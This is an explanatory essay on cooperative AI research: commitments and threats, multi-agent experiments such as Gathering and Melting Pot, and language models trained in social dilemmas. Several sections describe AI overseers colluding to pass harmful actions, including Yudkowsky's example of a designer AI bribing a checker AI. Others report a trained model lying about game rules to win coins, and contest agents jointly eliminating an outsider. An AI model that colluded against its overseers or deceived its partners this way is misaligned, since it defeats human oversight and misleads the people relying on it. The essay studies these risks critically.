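Commitment is more worrying still, because it can make threats credible. Suppose A's agent demands 2 from company B and says that A's boats will otherwise cut B's nets. Cutting them would cost B 5 and A 1. If A's agent can't bind itself, B's agent refuses, because it sees that carrying out the threat after a refusal would only cost A money. But if A's agent can make the kind of conditional commitment that solved the fishing dilemma, it can commit to cutting the nets if and only if B refuses. B's agent then pays, because losing 2 is better than losing 5.

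The payment moves 2 from B to A and leaves the total unchanged. A worse outcome is possible if B's agent has already committed never to pay, to deter threats, and A's agent doesn't find out in time. Both agents then keep their commitments, A's boats cut the nets, and the companies lose 6 between them.

Developers could not simply remove the ability to threaten, because punishment often sustains cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. The fine that kept the companies from overfishing is a threat, and so is the penalty clause in any contract. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that competition between groups may be a good way to teach cooperative skills. If so, the training could also teach coercion.

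### When AI overseers collude

Many alignment techniques rely on AI systems checking one another. One system does the work and another watches it, or several watch it and vote. Suppose each overseer lets a harmful action through 10% of the time. If three overseers make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, a harmful action gets through only when at least two miss it. The probability of that is

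3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%.

The improvement depends on the overseers' independence. The failure rate can't fall below the probability that they have agreed to let harmful actions through, no matter how many of them vote. If that probability is 5%, the three overseers fail about 7.7% of the time.

In the interview, Dafoe judged that collusion is probably "one of the biggest downsides to the Cooperative AI research programme" from the viewpoint of AGI safety. He also described the hope behind the voting schemes, which is that overseers with different training might not share a background or the same kind of misalignment, making it hard for them to coordinate.

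Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, expects that using one AI to check another will fail if the systems are intelligent enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he imagines an AI that designs molecular machinery and has the secret goal of making as many staples as possible. A second AI, whose secret goal is to make paperclips, checks the designs. The designer doesn't need to know the checker's goal. It can commit to giving half the universe to any agent that approves its designs, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. Or it can hide code in the design that would create a new superintelligence to divide the universe between the two AIs.

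Yudkowsky argues that people could not join such an arrangement because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences existed alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

The hidden superintelligence is much the same device as Shulman's jointly built arbiter, which two rival states could use to keep the peace but two AI systems could also use to cheat their supervisors.

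Yudkowsky's example assumes a lot about both systems. He says that human-level intelligences could not verify the designer's commitment in the way he describes, and the checker also has to want what the designer offers. If the checker values an honest report at 1, its share of the universe at 100 and a failed plan at 0, it should collude when it sees more than a 1% chance that the plan will succeed and the designer will keep its word. An agent that valued every extra unit of wealth equally, like the one Dafoe described, might collude on those terms. An agent with modest goals would have much less to gain, and an overseer that really wanted to protect people would have no reason to collude. Alignment work on the overseers therefore reduces the danger even if they keep getting better at cooperating.

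The fear of collusion is in some tension with the case for cooperative AI, because the obstacles to trust that Dafoe listed, such as strange goals and backdoors, would hinder collusion too. If Yudkowsky is right, superintelligent systems will learn to cooperate with or without DeepMind's multi-agent research, so the research can't make much difference at that level. It could do the most damage earlier, when AI systems can supervise each other but would still need help to collude. Overseers that run on the same underlying model as the system they watch might need less help, for the same reasons that near-copies are more likely to cooperate in a dilemma.

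### The case for socially unskilled AI

One way to avoid these dangers would be to keep AI systems bad at dealing with others for as long as possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe compared two hypothetical AIs. The first is far better than people at material science but an amateur at cooperation, and the second has the opposite strengths. Some safety researchers prefer the first because people would get economic and medical advances from systems too simple, socially and strategically, to outwit them. Dafoe named Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, as having expressed this view "fairly strongly in the past", but said he couldn't speak for them.

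The passages on collusion in *AGI Ruin* support part of this view, but they are about superintelligences and do not recommend an order in which to develop abilities. The view is closer to *Behaviorist genie*, an unsigned entry on Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed. A behaviourist genie is an AI designed not to model minds in any detail, apart from a short list of permitted models. *Behaviorist genie* argues that many difficulties arise when an AI has an advanced model of human or AI minds, including the risk that it will manipulate its programmers. An AI without such models could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

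With a restriction like this, programmers would also know that something had gone wrong if a system that should be thinking only about chemistry began to model them.

The entry acknowledges serious drawbacks. The designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe and correctable AI. They would also need a reliable way to tell when the system was modelling a person, which includes modelling anything that people partly affect. If human monitors had to approve each new topic, the system might ask for approval every second. An AI that doesn't understand people also has trouble learning what they value.

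A commenter on the Arbital entry would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people has a deeper flaw that will probably cause trouble anyway.

Developers have since built their main products on language models, which makes the strictest version of this plan impractical. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of bargaining, flattery, promises and lies, so they acquire some model of people from the start. Developers can still choose how much more skill at dealing with other agents to add through training. The worry about collusion still applies to that choice, and some systems, such as one for designing materials, may not need to negotiate well.

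### Why the founders still expected a net benefit

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues answered these worries with the hypothesis that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative skill tend, on balance, to improve welfare. They gave two theoretical arguments and one from history.

The first argument is that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while the harm to outsiders is a side effect, so if many parties become more skilled at cooperating, the direct benefits should often be larger in total. But the side effect can also be larger than the benefit. In the fishing example, the harm to outsiders is 10 and the direct benefit is 4. The agenda acknowledges that the argument depends on the social context and the kind of skill involved.

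They also argue that gains in coercion tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gets much of an advantage over the other, whereas two people who both become better at cooperating can both gain. They limit this argument mainly to coercion that only redistributes wealth, but add that deterrence often works for destructive abilities too, citing the caution of leaders with nuclear weapons. Cancellation can fail, as in the threat to cut the nets, where A's commitment to punish and B's commitment to refuse offset each other only if one side learns of the other's in time.

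The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to outdo small parasitic ones, from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to states. This is much stronger evidence about which structures prevail than about the welfare of those they absorbed or pushed aside.

Dafoe later compared cooperation to trade. Two people who start trading may drop their former partners, but he thinks global trade eventually benefits virtually everyone, because each partner looks for its best role in the world economy. That is reasonable when everyone has something to sell and some protection against robbery, but the farm animals in Wiblin's example had neither. The analogy can't settle whether people would keep both in an economy run by AI systems, which is the point in dispute.

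The most important words in the 2020 hypothesis are probably "broadly distributed". It would not apply if AI systems became much better at cooperating with each other but people did not become much better at cooperating with them. Dafoe thinks the hypothesis is probably true but wants researchers to test it, and says the possible downsides should be at the top of the field's agenda. He supports the research in the meantime because he thinks global coordination matters so much to how things turn out.

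### Choosing which skills to improve

Researchers can improve some cooperative skills more than others. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as good.

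The 2020 agenda had suggested some candidates. One was to use commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, instead of commitments that one party can make alone. This works well against the threat to cut the nets, since B would never sign a contract that let A do it. But it doesn't protect the customers, because both companies would gladly sign an agreement to hold back and wouldn't need the customers' signature. Another candidate was hardware that can prove what an agent has observed, which helps honest agents more than liars.

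In *Cooperative AI*, a post for beginners, a member of the Foundation's staff recalls thinking that the agenda's list of abilities sounded dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion require the same abilities. The writer still thinks so, but says that these abilities are developing outside cooperative AI anyway, and that the field should study them and steer their development. If that is right, it limits both the blame and the credit the research can receive for the abilities themselves.

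One reader commented that making AI systems more cooperative might lead to collusion that breaks an otherwise sound alignment scheme. The writer agreed, and replied that the Foundation's funding priorities included methods for detecting and preventing collusion. Another reader suggested giving agents surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about some harmless event as much as about a real loss, so that an extortionist threatens the harmless event instead. For example, if B's agent treated the sinking of a worthless buoy like the loss of its nets, and A's agent carried out a threat to sink the buoy, B would lose only the buoy. The same reader also noted that training agents to recognise liars might require developers to create lying agents.

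### Measuring whether a skill improves welfare

To test whether a skill is beneficial, a researcher could compare agents that have it with otherwise identical agents that lack it, in many different settings. For each setting e, the quantity of interest is

Δ(e) = W(e, with the skill) − W(e, without it),

where W is the total payoff of everyone affected, including people who take no part. The table applies this to the ability to make binding commitments, using the examples above.

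| Setting | W without commitment | W with commitment | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing, nobody else affected | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Fishing, customers lose 10 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| Threat to the nets, B pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to the nets, both sides committed | 0 | −6 | −6 |

An average over these settings would mean little because it depends on how common each one is. If a fraction s of fishing agreements harm customers in this way and the rest harm nobody, the average effect is 4(1 − s) − 6s, or 4 − 10s. Commitment is then beneficial overall if s is below 40% and harmful if it is above. Researchers can measure each Δ in a laboratory, but finding s requires knowledge of the world outside it.

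A skill that improves welfare robustly would have a positive Δ in nearly every realistic setting and no disastrous exceptions. The researcher would also have to vary who has the skill, since an ability that is harmless when everyone has it may be dangerous when only one agent does. At least some settings should include an overseer whom the agents could deceive together. A careful test would report each party's payoff as well as the total, because the total can rise even when one party gains at another's expense, as it did in the licence sale, where the buyer lost out.

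Clifton and Martin described their work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence as early-stage. As of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation still listed definitions and metrics as a high priority in its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. It also asked for research into how far beneficial abilities can be developed separately from harmful ones. Applicants may use multi-agent reinforcement learning, but they must explain why their results should apply to more advanced agents in complex settings.

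## What experiments in simulated worlds found

DeepMind's researchers ran these experiments on small neural networks that started with no knowledge and learned from reward alone. The researchers set the rewards themselves, usually one point for each apple or berry, so the agents weren't acting for anyone whose wishes they could misunderstand or ignore. Such experiments can show what leads groups of learners into and out of conflict, and whether agents that learn to cooperate with each other also cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They can't test whether a training method gets an AI to do what its user wants.

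### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues (2017) sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set so that they can fill in the payoff table for a sequential social dilemma. They use two cut-offs on a measure such as aggressiveness, and policies between the cut-offs belong to neither set.

Let C be a policy from the cooperative set and D one from the defecting set, and let V(X, Y) be the discounted reward that an agent can expect over the long run if it follows X while its partner follows Y. Then

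R = V(C, C), P = V(D, D), S = V(C, D), T = V(D, C).

These payoffs have to meet the usual conditions for a social dilemma, including greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), from at least one starting state. But agents have to learn how to cooperate (C) and defect (D), and one may be much harder to learn than the other.

The paper tests this idea in two games. In Gathering, the game with the apples and the beam, the experimenters varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out of play after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and defection means hunting alone. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are there, since a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers.

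Each agent was a deep Q-network, which uses Q-learning with a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The standard network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. It took in a colour image of the nearby part of the grid and produced a value for each of eight actions, including moving, turning and firing. Agents chose every action at random at first, and 10% of actions at random by the end of training. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning.

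After 40 million steps in Gathering, agents fired most often when apples were scarce and a hit removed a rival for a long time. Most differences in firing rate appeared early in training, and later changes were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger or the capture radius was wider.

None of that is surprising. The more interesting results came from changing the agents.

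| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Later rewards count for more | More | More |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less | Less |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, picking apples is easy and has little to do with the other agent, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill. In Wolfpack, chasing the prey alone is easy, but coordinating a hunt is difficult. The larger network was better at learning the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who looked only at the payoff table would have expected network size to have the same effect in both.

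Patience also has a different effect in Gathering than in the familiar result from the repeated fishing game. In the fishing game, a company that cared enough about later seasons had a reason to hold back, because overfishing would bring retaliation. In Gathering, patience can give an agent a reason to fire, because firing can mean giving up apples now for more later. Suppose that an agent gives up one apple to line up a shot and gains three extra apples about 20 steps later. With γ at 0.99, those three apples are worth 3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 2.5, so the shot is worthwhile. With γ at 0.9, they are worth about 0.4, so the agent does better to keep picking.

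This is roughly the kind of warning that Sammy Martin hoped such experiments would produce. It counts against the idea that more capable or more far-sighted learners will always cooperate more. But the paper compares only two network sizes, and a somewhat larger version of a tiny network is a poor stand-in for a more intelligent agent. Leibo and colleagues also say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises from habit and leaves out conscious deliberation.

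The payoff estimates also have a weakness. The cooperative Gathering policies came from agents trained in worlds with plenty of apples or short removals, and the defecting policies came from agents trained with scarce apples or long removals. The two sets could therefore differ in more than aggression, such as in how efficiently they collect scarce apples. This matters less for the comparison of network sizes, which relies on direct counts of firing and lone captures.

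### Guilt and envy as rewards

If selfish learners end up in conflict, one remedy is to give them a different reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often reject unfair outcomes. With N agents, where agent i receives reward rᵢ, its utility is

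Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The term with α penalises an agent for having less than others, and the term with β penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues informally describe these as simple models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

If one agent has a reward of 10 and another has 4, guilt lowers the richer agent's utility to 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7, and envy lowers the poorer agent's to 4 − 5 × 6 = −26.

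The agents in these experiments can also fine each other, which lowers the reward of the agent that imposes the fine by 1 and the target's by 50. If the poorer agent fines the richer one, their rewards go from 4 and 10 to 3 and −40. A selfish agent would never do this, because it would lose 1, but the envious agent's utility rises from −26 to 3. Envy therefore makes punishment worthwhile to the agent but wasteful overall, since the two agents' combined reward falls from 14 to −37.

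Guilt looks far too weak to matter in this example. If the richer agent could hand over one unit, the rewards would be 9 and 5, and its utility would fall from 9.7 to 8.8. In fact, with two agents, giving pays only if β is above ½. The effect is much stronger in a game with many steps, because Hughes and colleagues compare running totals instead of single rewards. Each agent's total e follows the rule

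eₜ = γλ eₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

where λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. An agent that collects a apples per step builds up a total of a/(1 − γλ). If γλ were 0.95, for illustration, that would be 20a. A guilty agent collecting a per step alongside one collecting b would then pay a penalty of 0.05 × 20(a − b), or a − b, at every step. That leaves it with a net reward of b, so it gains nothing by staying ahead.

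Hughes and colleagues tried both kinds of aversion in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the river is clean enough. Waste builds up until it covers 40% of the river, and each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. Some agent has to leave the field to clean it, but each agent can collect more apples if the others do the cleaning.

In Harvest, the danger is that agents pick too many apples. At each step, a picked apple has a 5% chance of growing back if three or more apples remain nearby, 2% if two do, 0.5% if one does and zero if none do. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an empty spot therefore takes 20 steps on average to recover in a dense patch and 200 with a single apple nearby. Once agents strip a patch bare, it doesn't grow back for the rest of the episode.

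A payoff table for five players who each cooperate or defect would have 32 cells, so the paper instead plots what a cooperator and a defector would each earn for every possible number of other cooperators. To get these curves, the researchers changed the games so that some agents could not defect, or could not cooperate. In Cleanup, for example, they removed some agents' ability to clean. The curves confirmed that both games are social dilemmas.

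Ordinary agents did badly in both. They learned with A3C, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, using an estimate of future reward. The two aversions helped in different places.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, with two of the five agents regularly cleaning | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent among five |

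In Cleanup, a guilty agent can soon discover that cleaning reduces its penalty, because cleaning creates apples for the others. A fine can discourage an agent from loitering in the field but does not make cleaning more attractive. Harvest requires agents to refrain from overpicking, and a fine at the moment they overpick works well.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. They conclude that the penalties work largely as an early warning, which lets an agent learn from an immediate signal instead of having to connect its picking to a shortage hundreds of steps later. This makes the result a little less impressive as a solution to selfishness, because some of the improvement comes from helping weak learners see consequences. An agent with more foresight might not need that help, but it could still choose to overpick.

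Both approaches also had serious drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest saved the apples but lost a great deal of reward to fines. The guilty agents in Cleanup were easy to exploit, so the penalty worked only when most of the group had it.

A smaller experiment in the paper's supplement placed two agents in separate rooms and gave the one on the left twice as many apples. The agent on the right could press a button that destroyed the other's uncollected apples, but gained nothing by doing so. Selfish agents left the button alone, while envious agents pressed it. In another version, guilty agents gave away apples from their own store. The envy term that made a group sustainable in Harvest therefore also produced something very like spite, discussed earlier as a reason advanced agents might fight even when they could settle. Anyone who wanted to use inequity aversion as a safety measure would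 have to explain how to get agents to police one another without also destroying what others have.

Hughes and colleagues wanted to learn which individual tendencies help people cooperate, and to build agents that deal with each other in a more human way. They did not present the work as a safety measure. They argued against simply training every agent on the group's total reward, because agents trained that way come to depend on their training partners and may do badly in a mixed population. Later tests with unfamiliar partners supported this.

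### Learning to enforce a rule

People often regulate each other's behavior by punishing those who break a shared rule, without any built-in penalty for inequality. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how a group of learners could acquire this habit.

In one experiment, agents forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison acts slowly, so agents struggle to learn which berry made them ill. In some groups the poisonous berry is taboo, and agents punish anyone who eats it. As with inequity aversion, this gives agents a social signal sooner than the natural one, because the punishment comes immediately and the illness doesn't. Agents in these groups learned to avoid the poisonous berry better than agents in groups without the taboo.

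The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. The agents learned to enforce and obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and the group did better during the middle stages of training, even though the new rule made them give up safe food and spend time punishing each other over it. The extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. Agents learn to obey a taboo once others have learned to punish violations, so this practice also helped with the rule that mattered.

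This experiment bears on alignment more directly than most. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already argued that developers cannot simply write human norms into an AI system. People follow many norms without noticing them and enforce norms through informal criticism and exclusion as well as courts, so AI systems will often have to learn the rules from how people behave. The paper also gives a formal model in which groups with more "silly rules" get higher payoffs, as long as the rules themselves don't lower payoffs. Köster and colleagues added evidence that agents learning by trial and error could also benefit from such rules.

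These experiments did not test whether an AI can learn human norms. The experimenters chose the taboos, and no humans took part. The agents also learned to enforce a useless rule along with a useful one. An agent that learns norms by noticing what others punish has no obvious way to tell a good rule from a bad one, and could help a bad convention survive. Alignment researchers would want to know when agents stop enforcing a rule that has become harmful. The 2020 agenda's concern about lock-in also depends on this.

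In DeepMind's post on the paper, Köster and colleagues (2022) recommended the method mainly for modeling complex social interactions and creating richer simulations of the world. As with Gathering, the stated purpose was closer to social science than to safety.

### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

In the experiments so far, agents mostly trained and performed alongside the same partners. That can make a method look better than it is, because agents that learn together adapt to each other's quirks, and their cooperation may collapse with a new partner. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the paper on the benchmark's second version, warns that researchers who don't test for this risk overestimating their progress.

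In their 2021 paper on Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues call a simulated world without its inhabitants a substrate. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population of co-players that the agents under test, called the focal population, never met in training. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates for two to sixteen players.

DeepMind also used reinforcement learning to make the background agents. A designer rewarded an agent for a specific event, such as cleaning, and then linked several trained behaviours with a few lines of ordinary code. One background agent in Clean Up, a version of the Cleanup game, cleans only while others are cleaning. Making agents this way takes much less work than inventing a new world for every test, which let the team produce more than 80 scenarios.

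Scenarios differ in the balance between the two populations. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and must maintain their cooperation when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority, often in a society with its own conventions. In universalisation tests, copies of one focal agent fill every place, which shows whether a group relies on a fixed division of labour. One algorithm did well in a game about running chemical reactions but badly in the universalisation test, because some agents had become specialists that depended on others to do the remaining work.

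The score for a scenario starts from the average reward of the m focal agents:

R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m.

Leibo and colleagues rescale this so that the worst agent they tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (R̄ − worst)/(best − worst).

If two focal agents visit a group of six and earn 30 and 50, their average is 40. If the worst tested agents averaged 10 and the best 60, the score is (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6. The score doesn't count what happens to the other six agents, so it would be 0.6 whether the focal agents helped or harmed them.

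The top of the scale is not a true maximum either. To estimate how well an agent could do, the researchers trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios. But they trained the exploiters to be selfish, which kept them from getting the best score in Clean Up and one of the harvesting games. A score of 1 in those two games is therefore only the best result among the agents compared.

The original tests compared three algorithms: A3C, the established standard; V-MPO, which had done very well on single-agent problems; and OPRE, which was designed for several agents. Each agent trained for a billion steps. V-MPO scored highest on average, followed by OPRE and then A3C, but its lead came from competitive games. In mixed-motive games the three scored about the same, so OPRE had no clear advantage where its multi-agent design might have been most expected to help. None of the three learned anything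 useful in the two cooking games, where players have to prepare recipes together.

The researchers also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, whose agents shared their rewards. In Clean Up, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Overall, though, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. In a version of Stag Hunt, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as the selfish versions, but much worse in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators during training, so defectors easily exploited them.

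Part of this matters for alignment because an agent that behaves well only among agents like itself may be unsafe to release into a mixed population, and the problem may not show in its training score. A developer who wanted generous agents would have to train or test them with partners that exploit generosity.

But Leibo and colleagues report in the appendix that the background agents earned more on average when joined by prosocial agents than by selfish ones. The prosocial agents usually did not make the background agents' rewards more unequal. In a version of Chicken, they greatly increased the average reward but also slightly increased inequality, probably because not every background agent could find a generous partner. The general pattern did not hold in the cooking and chemistry games, because the prosocial agents had not learned the necessary skills and made poor partners.

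The main score therefore tended to favour selfish agents, while the secondary measure favoured agents that did more for others. Leibo and colleagues suggested that the effect on the background population might indicate how trained agents would affect people, and they connected it to AI safety research on harmful side effects. This is probably the most useful part of Melting Pot for alignment, since it requires only measuring what happens to those the agents meet, even if the agents have no principal. In 2021, however, it was an additional measure for people with a practical application in mind and was not part of the main score.

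Other researchers could also use Melting Pot without its central feature, the held-out scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that learn to predict their surroundings and communicate with each other, uses four of the suite's games but none of those scenarios. It also replaces the agents' individual rewards with the group's total reward. The paper states this choice openly, and it was reasonable for a study of communication. But it turns a mixed-motive problem into one of pure coordination, so an improvement in these games doesn't show how agents handle selfish strangers. Counting papers that use Melting Pot would therefore overstate how much research has addressed its original question.

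### What won the Melting Pot contest

The 2023 contest, sponsored by Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave outsiders a chance to do better and attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the report on the results, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and kinds of partner.

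Teams had to submit agents for four worlds. Clean Up has seven players. In an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents first collect tokens that determine how they will play. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant berries that grow faster when more of them are the same colour, but disagree about which colour is best. In Territory: Rooms, nine players can live peacefully on their own land or invade their neighbours'.

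During development, teams could test their agents on 22 public scenarios. The organisers held back another 51 for the final ranking, though for ten days they let teams see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. Scores used a different scale from the original paper's, with 1 representing the best previously published baseline. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight scored above 1.

Several of the eight used reinforcement learning, and Trivedi and colleagues take their success as significant progress on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The winner, however, was a set of hand-written rules for each world and used no learning. It also had a standard search method for finding paths and a way of telling its own teammates from background agents. Its designers watched how the rules performed, fixed the weak points and tried again. The organisers say it succeeded partly because the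 games were simple, with rules a person can easily understand.

Other results raise more serious doubts about the benchmark. The two highest-ranked teams excelled in some worlds and did very badly in others. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, and this was especially severe with hand-written policies. Videos showed two focal agents working together to eliminate the only background agent in the world, then dividing its territory.

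This had the same structure as collusion, since two agents coordinated well and left an outsider worse off, but it was not collusion in the full sense because that world had no people or overseers. It was an excellent result under the contest's scoring, because Trivedi and colleagues ranked teams only by the focal agents' average reward, even though they had defined social welfare as the total reward of everyone in the scenario. They chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare, but the best entries found ways to achieve those goals without promoting it.

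The organisers say they had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between the two populations, and had not allowed for people writing that difference into their code. They would now rank teams separately in each world, use more varied scenarios and include several measures of welfare. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes their next contest, which used language-model agents.

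A shared benchmark seemed the contribution least likely to come from market pressure alone, which made Melting Pot a promising candidate for differential progress. But a public test can also direct effort towards the wrong ability, as it did in the contest, where the prize went to the entry whose agents did best for their own group. Still, it took a public contest with a cash prize to reveal the problem so clearly, and the organisers could see it because their data included the background agents' rewards.

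### Whether the scores measure cooperation or competence

To score well in Melting Pot, an agent needs many abilities unrelated to cooperation, such as finding its way around, recognising objects and collecting berries quickly. A high score could reflect these abilities, cooperation or both.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to separate them using the contest results. Leibo is one of the paper's five authors. The contest organisers had labelled each of the 51 held-out scenarios for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a local convention. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and any demand not associated with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder, which left seven demands.

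For each entry, they then estimated an ability θ for every demand and a "base chance" ρ, which represents how well the entry copes when a demand is absent. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. The number is θ if the scenario has that demand and ρ if it does not.

Suppose, for example, that entry A has a base chance of 0.97 and a reciprocity of 0.6, while entry B has 0.9 for both. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, A should score 0.97⁷, or about 0.81, and B should score 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, A should score 0.97⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.50, while B stays at 0.48. A scores higher even in the scenario designed to test reciprocity, although B is much better at it.

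In the contest, entries with higher scores had significantly higher base chances. They were also better at some of the cooperative demands, but not consistently, and some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The entries did not differ much in forgiveness, teaching or working under time pressure. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The winner, which was hand-written, had high base chances, as did several entries that used learning.

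Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for the corresponding abilities are imprecise. The ability profiles cover only the entries for which the model explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Because the authors discarded more than half of the original demands, the base chance could reflect some cooperative skills that the remaining seven do not cover. They also did not model differences between the four worlds, so an entry that did extremely well in one of them might appear to have a high general ability.

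Even the model's success at prediction is narrower than it seems. For most entries, the data consisted of 16 average scores from each scenario, and the authors used 653 of these scores to fit the model and 163 to test it. Neither number is a multiple of 16, so at least one scenario had scores in both sets. If they divided the scores at random, as is usual, the model was mostly predicting further episodes of scenarios it already had data on. That is much easier than predicting how an agent will behave in a new social situation, which is what a safety test would need to cover.

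The analysis gives good reason to think that Melting Pot's main score mixes cooperation with competence, but its estimate of how much each contributes is much less reliable. A more direct test would use pairs of scenarios in the same world, with the same number of players, that differ only in whether success depends on cooperating with the background agents. An agent that was better at finding and collecting berries would score higher in both scenarios. An agent that was better at cooperating would have a smaller drop in score from the scenario that doesn't require cooperation to the one that does. Researchers could use the background agents' own rewards to check whether the agent had cooperated with them or found a way to do without them.

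## What experiments with language models found

A language model has advantages in a social dilemma that DeepMind's small networks lacked. Its training data covers the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can communicate with its partner, and its developer has usually trained it to be helpful and considerate. If such a model still learns to take everything it can, a lack of knowledge was probably not the main reason that simple learners did so.

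Universities did most of this work in 2025 and 2026. Two of the six main studies have an author at Google DeepMind, Joel Leibo in both cases.

### What ordinary training does to cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, trained language models in social dilemmas. They used GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The models play a game several times from the same random starting conditions, and GRPO compares each result with the average of the others, then makes the moves from the better games more likely. Each model played against a copy of itself, and each copy was rewarded only for its own payoff.

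The first of the three games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, two players divide hats, books and balls that each of them values at either 1 or 10. This is a text version of a 2018 negotiation game developed by a group that included Leibo and Marc Lanctot, who also worked on Gathering.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players each send one message and then say how many coins they want. If together they ask for more coins than there are, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

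The reported payoffs are consistent with ten coins per round. If the players always give all the coins to whoever values them more, one player scores 100 in each round and the other scores 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both ask for all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs started higher and gradually fell to that level. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other which hand they held but still asked for all the coins.

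Restraint could have been as stable as greed, because the players met repeatedly and could have rewarded each other for holding back. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had reported in 1996 that small networks tend to learn constant defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result predates DeepMind. Piche and colleagues showed that it also holds for language models, even though the models started out inclined to cooperate. However, they trained each model on a single game, whereas developers train on many kinds of task at once, which might weaken or hide the effect.

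The greedy behavior also worked against a stronger model. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The smaller model was rewarded only for coins, and it learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

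### Training an agent to allow for its partner's learning

One remedy is to reward each agent for the total payoff. Agents trained this way did very well with each other, averaging 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, but against a greedy agent they earned 17.5 while the greedy agent earned 50.6. Melting Pot's prosocial agents had the same weakness.

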